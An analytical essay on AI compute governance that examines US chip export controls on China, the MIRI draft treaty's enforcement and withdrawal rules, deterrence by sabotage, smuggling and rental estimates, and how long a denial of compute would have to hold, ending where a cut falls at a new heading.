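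Officials can also estimate compute in advance. Nobody can say with confidence what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it, but the size of a training run is fairly easy to work out. If a run needs T operations, and a developer has n chips that each perform f operations a second and are busy for a share u of the time, it takes

T / (n × f × u)

seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them, busy half the time, need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations and two years for one of 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the larger figure to train its V3 model. A rule that kept anyone from secretly gathering more than sixteen chips would therefore make large secret training runs impractically slow.

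Chips are still an imperfect target, because better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs and a company can rent chips abroad over the internet instead of importing them.

### Four questions to ask of a measure

A government can cut off chips to weaken a rival, or cut them off until the rival does something. Four questions help to tell which it is doing:

- Does the sender make a demand?
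- Would meeting the demand end the measure?
- Can the target meet it?
- Would the measure work even if the target never changed its mind?

A measure can coerce only if the sender makes a demand, the target can meet it, and meeting it brings relief. A measure constrains if it works even if the target never changes its mind, and some measures do both.

Fines are almost purely coercive. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can avoid further fines by following the rules. If it would rather pay, it still has the chips to carry on, unless the fine bankrupts it.

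### The American chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips, build supercomputers and make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justifies the restrictions on the grounds that China uses such chips to produce advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), to make military planning faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses such as the surveillance of its own citizens.

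These purposes refer to China's conduct, but the announcement names no step, such as ending the surveillance, that China could take to have the controls lifted. The controls can also work even if Beijing never changes its policy, so their main aim was constraint. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment fit this reading, because a ban on chips would achieve much less if China could buy the machines to make them. For chip factories in China above a certain technical level, the bureau would deny licenses by default if a Chinese company owned the factory and decide case by case if a multinational did.

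It is less clear exactly what the United States wanted to constrain. If the target was China's military, the controls resemble CoCom's strategic embargo. But *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the goal as degrading China's advanced computing in general, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the previous month that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. This broader aim is closer to what Mastanduno calls economic warfare. Slowing China's AI industry would count as a success under the broader aim, but it would not be evidence that China's weapons were any worse.

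One part of the 2022 package does make a demand. American officials visit foreign companies to check who is using sensitive goods, and in China they need the government's cooperation. Under the new policy, if the host government prevented a check for 60 days, the company would go on the Unverified List, a warning list for exporters. If the obstruction lasted another 60 days, the bureau could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from much American technology. The policy therefore puts pressure on a government through its companies. Beijing can comply by letting the inspectors in, but a company that would welcome them may be unable to arrange the visit. The prospect of being removed from the list was believable, since the bureau took nine parties off the Unverified List the same day, while adding 31.

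China's foreign ministry rejects the distinction between constraint and coercion. In November 2026 its spokesperson called new American chip restrictions "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Diplomats use that phrase for almost any economic pressure. In the narrower sense of pressure meant to change conduct, it fits some of what Washington later did with the main 2022 rules, but not the rules themselves.

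### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within American export limits. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped the chip's export to China in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the change was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

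If so, the ban had become a means of coercion, whatever its original purpose. China got relief by supplying magnets, which have no bearing on what its army does with AI chips, so the deal left the original danger in place. Iran, by contrast, got relief under the 2015 nuclear agreement only after it had removed many of the machines that worried the senders. If the H20 was too weak to be dangerous, as a defender of the deal could argue, then the April ban had little value as a constraint.

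In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. This condition affected Nvidia and its customers but did not require Beijing to change how it uses AI.

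Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

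By then China was limiting the trade too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

A sender gains little leverage by withholding something that the target's government is already keeping out. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips more than their government did. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The threat of a new ban would therefore have worried ByteDance more than Beijing, but only Beijing could make the kind of concession Washington might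 want.

### November and December 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tried to close the rental loophole. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The department's statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

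The rule is meant to constrain China by imposing requirements on others. A data center in Malaysia, for example, can presumably keep its access to American chips by identifying its customers. Bills in the Senate would go further and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Denial requires the cooperation of everyone along the supply chain except the target, and the sender may have to coerce some of them.

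The day after the rule came out, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two got on well in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

China could also use supply restrictions as leverage. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Beijing had suspended, until later in November, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington did not resolve the dispute over its latest move. The two governments had until January 10 to extend their trade truce. The Chinese threat is a clear case of coercion because the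 demand is explicit and the United States can meet it.

Enforcement can also become part of the bargaining with China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. After the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late against the company, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. If Trump was right, the controls constrained China less than they could have because officials gave priority to good relations.

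Many members of Congress want a constraint that nobody can trade away. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, the door "must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away. Shutting the door for good makes sense as constraint but not as coercion, because China could do nothing to reopen it. One pending bill would let Congress review licenses for advanced chips, which would make it harder for a president to offer them in a trade deal.

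### What a draft treaty would do about noncompliance

A country can restrict exports by itself, but limiting AI development everywhere would require an international agreement, and researchers have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, draws on the same treaties. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

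Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in declared facilities open to inspectors. They would also restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to train. The draft treats three kinds of uncooperative country differently:

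| Country | What the draft provides for | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | Members normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking equipment | It joins and accepts monitoring |
| Member in violation | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or attack | It stops, or it loses the chips |
| Withdrawing member | It must remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during a 12-month notice period | It presumably has to rejoin |

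For a country that never joined, the answer to all four questions is yes. The coalition wants it to join. Joining would end the ban on chips, because members may normally buy them from one another. Most governments could accept inspections without losing power. If the country refuses, the ban still limits which AI models it can train. China has no comparable way to end the American controls on it.

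The rules for sales of chipmaking equipment would be stricter. Even sales to a member would need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

When one member files a complaint against another, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining member can take it to the Executive Council. The Council can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in an emergency, members should try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before resorting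 to Protective Actions.

Under this procedure, either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of a suspected site. They would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and neither the voting rules nor the article on disputes excludes a member accused of a violation.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. The two leading powers, the United States and China, would also each have their own inspectors and intelligence agencies watching the other. In practice, each would keep to the treaty mainly out of fear of what the other might do.

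A member that takes Protective Actions must publicly state the conditions for ending them. The actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or lost the chips. The target can end an attack by changing its conduct, but the attack can also succeed without the target's agreement.

The withdrawal clause is probably the weakest. It relies on a government giving up its most valuable chips just after it has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and that sanctions did not stop its program. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Members could then still deny a country the use of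 chips it already had.

### The case for denial

Coercion requires the target country to believe both the sender's threats and its promises. Denial does not, because a country that is short of chips cannot train a very large model whatever it believes.

Denial is also easier to verify. A foreign government can hardly tell whether the chips in a Chinese data center are running a shopping site or planning a missile strike, so it would struggle to enforce a demand that China stop using AI for military purposes. It can more easily find out whether a large shipment of chips has arrived. Scher and colleagues likewise think that inspectors under their own treaty could detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of an existing one for dangerous work.

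Another reason to deny compute is the fear that a model could cause a catastrophe soon after its developer trains it. A penalty imposed after the violation would then come too late, but a developer without the chips could not train the model.

But denial also blocks harmless uses, since hospitals and banks use the same chips as armies. The MIRI draft softens this by letting countries outside the treaty rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors can see how the chips are used. Huang has long objected that giving up the Chinese market harms the American technology industry, though he has an obvious interest in selling there.

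The record on sanctions only partly supports the aim of denying compute. UN sanctions constrained more often than they coerced, but they were not effective in any of the seven episodes over nuclear programs, which most resemble AI enforcement. AI chips may be easier to deny than nuclear parts because few firms can make the best ones.

### Members that already have chips

A ban on new chips does little to a country that already has many. If a member of the MIRI treaty had 100,000 H100s, a run on all of them at the speed assumed earlier would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. A run a thousand times as large would take about four months. Even if other members stopped selling it chips on the first day, the shorter run would finish long before the end of the five days allowed for an explanation.

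Chips also differ from the militia's fuel in the earlier example because use does not consume them. A stock of chips provides computing capacity for several years. Only inspectors still inside the building could order a member to switch its chips off. If the member expels them, the other members can persuade it, frighten it or destroy the chips.

Whether fear would be enough depends on what the member hopes to gain. Let G be the value it puts on finishing a forbidden project, q the chance that it finishes before the others stop it, and C what it loses if they do stop it. It holds back if

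(1 − q)C > qG.

If the prize G is 100 and the penalty C is 20, the member holds back as long as it puts its chance of finishing below about 17 percent. But some governments may value superintelligence far more because they think it would bring them lasting military and economic dominance. If G is 1,000, the member holds back only if it puts its chance below 2 percent, and doubling the penalty to 40 raises that threshold only to about 4 percent. When the prize looks this large, harsher sanctions help little, and the other members have to convince the would-be violator that it will almost certainly fail.

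The illustration assumes that the government expects to benefit from building superintelligence. If the government agreed with MIRI that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, G would be negative and nobody would need to deter it. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force available mainly for governments that disagree.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence between powerful rivals, without a treaty. They propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. They think this regime already exists between the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. For rogue actors, they recommend nonproliferation, a policy of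 denying them dangerous AI capabilities.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could punish the other by destroying its cities. But the threat of sabotage is closer to Pape's coercion by denial, because sabotage takes away what the state hoped to gain. In the condition above, sabotage lowers q. If the threat fails to deter the state and its rivals carry it out, the sabotage can still constrain the state by delaying its project.

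It is hard to know whether such deterrence already exists, since a government that holds back may have other reasons. The demand not to seek dominance is also vague, because every leading country wants to be ahead in AI and a rival would have to decide when ordinary ambition had become a bid for dominance. A limit of 10^24 operations is much clearer, even if it is set at the wrong level. Sabotage could also start a war. Under the MIRI draft, members promise not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions, but a government that has broken the rest of the treaty may not keep that promise.

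### The same supply cut on an outsider and a member

Suppose two countries each import 10,000 chips a year. One never joined the treaty and has 1,000 chips. The other is a member with 200,000, and the coalition has caught it breaking the rules. The coalition stops sales to both.

After two years, the outsider has 1,000 chips instead of 21,000, a loss of 95 percent. The member has 200,000 instead of 220,000, a loss of 9 percent. The same measure has severely constrained the outsider but hardly affected what the member can do.

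The member may still give in, because its chips will age while other countries buy better ones. If it can regain access by readmitting inspectors and ending the forbidden work, it may decide that the violation is not worth a lasting cutoff. This is ordinary coercion, so it works only if the member trusts the coalition to restore access as promised.

The outsider can also end the chip cutoff by joining the coalition. Whether it wants to join depends on how much it wants chips and how much it dislikes inspections. The coalition does not need to persuade it, because the ban limits the outsider even if it stays out.

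A supply cut would work least well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States is home to the leading chip designer, and China is building its own supply chain. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the makers of the special memory used in AI chips could in theory cut off the United States, but they depend on it for much else. A middle-sized member that imports all its chips is far easier to coerce this way.

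### What these measures signal

The 2022 controls also sent a signal. Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler said they showed that "U.S. technological leadership is about values as well as innovation." The mention of surveillance and human rights abuses pointed to a norm that China had broken.

Later decisions weakened that message. Allowing the sale of a chip in return for a 25 percent tariff, or as part of a deal over magnets, makes it harder to believe that the United States withheld weaker chips on principle. China's foreign ministry says the real purpose is to suppress Chinese industry. Other countries can find this plausible without trusting Beijing, because American officials speak openly of staying ahead.

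A treaty could state its norm more clearly because the senders would be bound by it too. The MIRI draft bars every member, including the two that would lead the coalition, from building superintelligence, and an attack on a violator would come with a public explanation of its purpose. But countries outside the treaty would also see that the two strongest AI powers decide who may own advanced chips and can veto findings against themselves. Some would probably conclude that the norm was a pretext for keeping other countries behind.

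## How long a denial of compute would have to hold

A ban on missile parts delays a program that needs a fixed number of parts. But training does not use up chips, and better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs to reach a given capability. A target that never receives another chip may therefore still reach that capability if it waits long enough.

### A fixed level or a lead

The sender may want to keep the target below a fixed level of capability, such as having a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The MIRI draft treaty has this kind of aim, since it would stop every country short of superintelligence. Or the sender may want to keep the target some distance behind the leader, whatever level the leader has reached. The American controls on China fit this aim better, since officials have spoken of keeping as large a lead as possible.

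A target can pass the fixed level in the same year that it falls further behind the leader. A sender therefore has to choose whether the ban is meant to keep the target below that level or behind the leader before it can say how long the ban must last.

### A target with a tenth of the compute

Let R be the number of chips a developer would need today to train a model at the fixed level, and S the number the target has. Better algorithms divide R by k each year, and S changes by a factor of g. The target reaches the level after

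ln(R/S) / ln(kg)

years.

Suppose the target has a tenth of the chips it needs and gets no more. If the number it needs halves every year (k = 2), that number falls to an eighth of its starting level after three years and a sixteenth after four, so the target's stock is enough after 3.3 years. If the target also loses a tenth of its chips each year (g = 0.9), its stock is enough after 3.9 years.

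That is a short time for a tenfold shortage. A harsher ban that held the target to a hundredth of the chips it needs, with no losses, would add only another 3.3 years.

A target can finish sooner if it accepts a longer training run. Suppose the full set of chips would finish the job in three months. With a tenth of them, the target could start at once and finish in 30 months, or wait a year for better algorithms and finish in 27 months in total. If it waited until the run itself would take only three months, it would finish after 43. The slower runs tie up every chip the target has for more than a year. A company with customers to serve could hardly accept that, but a government might.

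### The chips China already has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the Chinese total at about 2.8 million, including compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

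In about ten hours, one percent of that stock could complete the largest run the MIRI draft allows, so a ban on new chips comes too late to keep China below a limit that low. Denial could still matter for much larger runs, which need many chips working together. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI.

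How long chips last is uncertain, partly because most are new. Epoch AI counts Nvidia chips sold since 2022 and expects these to make up a very large majority of the existing stock. If a fifth of the chips failed each year instead of a tenth, the target in the example would need 4.9 years instead of 3.9. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity, but a target under an embargo would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

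### Smuggled and rented compute

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the compute in the country. Smuggling seems to have tripled, from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

The institute estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips alleged in indictments and news investigations to have gone missing from legitimate trade, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated how many sellers were active in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

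This agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. That assumption is influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 is only partly independent of Epoch AI's, because both studies borrowed from the same CNAS model. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion in servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

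Calculating a leakage rate from these totals requires guessing how many chips China would have bought without controls. If it would have bought a fifth of the 20 million sold worldwide, or 4 million, smugglers delivered about a sixth of that amount.

At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang admitted for the first time that smuggling had occurred, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). House investigators had questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours two days earlier, Mollman reports. Huang told the senators he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025 and had not known that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, was diverting chips.

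The testimony did not make the estimates more precise, because Huang would not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established. McGuire sees a huge compliance failure at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, the written version of the testimony, says that "no company alone can stop smuggling." This claim suits Nvidia because it spreads the responsibility, but it is probably true, since many chips reach their users through other companies and Nvidia cannot search a warehouse or read customs files.

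Renting is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese customers use only part of that capacity, but losing their share would still hurt them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

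Rented compute is in one respect easier to deny than smuggled chips. A smuggled chip keeps working for years after the authorities close the smuggling route, but a data center can cut off a customer overnight. The American remote access rule of November 2026 could therefore reduce the compute available to China within months, if data centers can identify their customers.

### What Huawei can make

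Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output for the year, which is 23 million H100-equivalents.

Even this modest figure depends on foreign parts. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, and Chinese factories still make little of it. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

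Advance warning also weakened the American controls on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign units before the controls took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so for two years the controls limited production much less than they will from now on.

With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, this would rise to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would add four to six times China's present stock in a single year. The forecast is encouraging for a sender that wants to preserve a lead, but if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level, the ban on imports may stop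 mattering around 2030.

### How fast the requirement falls

The speed at which algorithms improve is the least certain quantity. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki page, cites an older Epoch AI study of language models in which efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. It is therefore fairly cautious to assume that the requirement halves once a year.

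The table shows how long a target that has a tenth of the chips it needs would take to get enough. In the last column, the target's stock grows by a third each year, which is about the proportion that Huawei's 2026 output would add to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock.

| Requirement halves every | Stock stays the same | Stock shrinks by a tenth a year | Stock grows by a third a year |
|---|---|---|---|
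| 5 months | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 9.5 years | 3.6 years |

In most rows, algorithmic progress matters more than whether chips wear out. That progress may also come in jumps. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. More compute contributed to that rise, but a new method can shorten the wait by an amount nobody predicted when the ban began.

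The bottom row shows what a curb on algorithmic research could do. If an agreement slowed the halving of the compute requirement from every year to every two years, the ban would hold the target back for 6.6 years instead of 3.3. For a target that also lost a tenth of its chips each year, the delay would be 9.5 years instead of 3.9. Such a target would never reach the level if halving took longer than about six and a half years, because its stock of chips would shrink faster than the requirement.

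A curb on research, which the MIRI draft includes, would be much harder to enforce than a ban on chips, because inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can tell what the people there are working on. Denying compute may slow the research somewhat, since scientists need chips to test new methods. Still, a sender that wants to deny a fixed level of capability for decades would probably need both restrictions, and its plan would last only as long as both held.

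### Why a lead behaves differently

Better algorithms help a target reach a fixed level, but they do not help it catch up with a leader that uses them too. If both sides have the same algorithms, the target's position relative to the leader depends on how fast each side adds chips.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose the leader's stock grows at that rate, the target starts with a tenth as many chips and gets no more, and the requirement for any given model halves every year for both. The lag in the last column is the time since the leader could do what the target can do now:

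| Years of complete denial | Target's chips as a share of the leader's | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 4% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 0.6% | 3.1 years |

The target in this table passes the fixed level from the earlier example after 3.3 years. By then, it is more than three years behind the leader, and the gap is growing.

Each year of complete denial adds about seven months to the lag. Once the ban ends, the target can buy chips again and begin to catch up, so the ban has to last as long as the sender wants a lead. A sender with this aim can tolerate more leakage, however, because a target whose stock grows 2.5 times a year through smuggling and home production stays 1.4 years behind.

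The table assumes that both sides learn of improvements at once. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the target falls further behind than the table shows. If the target can easily copy the leader's models, it does better than its chips alone would allow.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the American government's testing center, gets similar results. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

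Other measures make the gap look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Six months later, in October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so the two evidently measure different things.

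A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, especially on tests where all good models score near the maximum. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored within a few points of the best American models on competition mathematics. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, against 61 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 80 percent for its Mythos Preview. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier on cyber tasks. Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so an analyst must either compare the Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it, or compare smoothed trends.

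The average lag of seven months is shorter than the difference in compute alone would imply. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Under the assumptions in the table above, that ratio should put China about fifteen months behind, or nine months even with the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress.

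Copying may explain part of the difference. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from compute that someone else paid for. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, think it is not the only explanation. Chinese developers have also become more efficient. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why that model is much weaker at cyber tasks than expected from its other abilities.

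National totals are also a crude guide to what one company can train, because American firms divide their chips among many customers and competing models. The comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the American lead if American companies hold back stronger ones.

A shortage of chips in China could have causes other than the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Moonshot's forecast of slower releases is better evidence that denial constrains its target, because it concerns a specific loss to one company. But it is only a forecast, and Moonshot might find another supplier.

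### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

In the delay model, domestic production can make a long ban pointless. Critics of the American controls think the ban itself creates that production. Huang has warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls continue to keep American firms out, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?*. On this view, Nvidia's absence gives Huawei customers, revenue and experience that it would otherwise have to compete for.

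Huawei's order book supports this. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI describes how the effect could build on itself, as Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips write software for Huawei's, find the faults and help Huawei fix them, which makes the next chip easier to use.

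The opposing case is about supply. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Customers are of limited use to a company that cannot get enough memory or print fine enough circuits, and the controls cover both. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, but adds that Chinese companies have found ways to work around their constraints.

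Both sides can be right, because the controls increase demand for Chinese chips while limiting how many China can make. The balance may also change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban blocks a million chips a year and prompts the target to make an extra 250,000 in the first year, 500,000 in the second, and so on. The extra production matches the blocked imports in the fourth year, but the target doesn't make up its total loss until the end of the seventh. The ban therefore suits a sender that needs to restrict the target's supply for five years, but not one that needs to do so for fifteen, unless it can also block the machines and memory that the extra production requires.

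Beijing's own policy also weakens the critics' argument. It has been limiting purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows them, so it evidently wants a domestic industry with or without American controls. Lifting the ban would give Chinese companies more compute now but might do little to discourage Huawei. Nobody can measure how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, and the illustration's estimate of 250,000 could be far too high or too low.

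### The states that have to stay aligned

Five governments can do most to keep advanced chips, or the means of making them, from a target:

| State | What its companies supply | What the target would gain if it stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips, some chipmaking tools | The best chips, ready to use |
| Taiwan | TSMC's processors | Its own designs, made with about twice the density Chinese factories can manage |
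| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | An end to Huawei's present bottleneck |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | The ability to print finer circuits at home |
| Japan | Tools for etching, coating and thinning silicon | Substitutes for American tools |

How quickly a defection would matter depends on the good supplied. Chips and memory would help China within months. A lithography machine has to be installed in a factory first, so its effects would take years to appear but would also last for years.

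South Korea may matter most in the near term. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would rise from just under one million H100-equivalents to about eleven million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale, worth more than $40 billion, implausible, but for South Korean companies selling openly it would be ordinary trade. Even then, Huawei would make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia, so South Korea's defection would do far more damage to a ban meant to keep China below a fixed level of compute than to the American lead.

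Existing controls already have gaps between countries. They cover the tools that the American company Lam Research makes for etching vertical connections through a chip, but not those made by Japan's Tokyo Electron. Huawei hopes to compensate for its coarser circuits by stacking chips, and many of the machines for doing so are not controlled. The Dutch company Besi is one of the main makers of these machines, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The more a company depends on Chinese customers, the harder it will be for its government to join a new restriction.

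Congress may try to decide the matter for the allies. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, including the older type that China can still buy. This could quickly close a gap in the denial of compute. But an ally that cooperates under pressure may stop once the pressure ends, and all five countries will change governments many times if the denial has to last for decades.

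The countries that chips pass through also have to cooperate. Malaysia and Singapore make few of the goods in the table, but their customs officers and data centers help determine how much compute still reaches the target.

### What could end the need for denial

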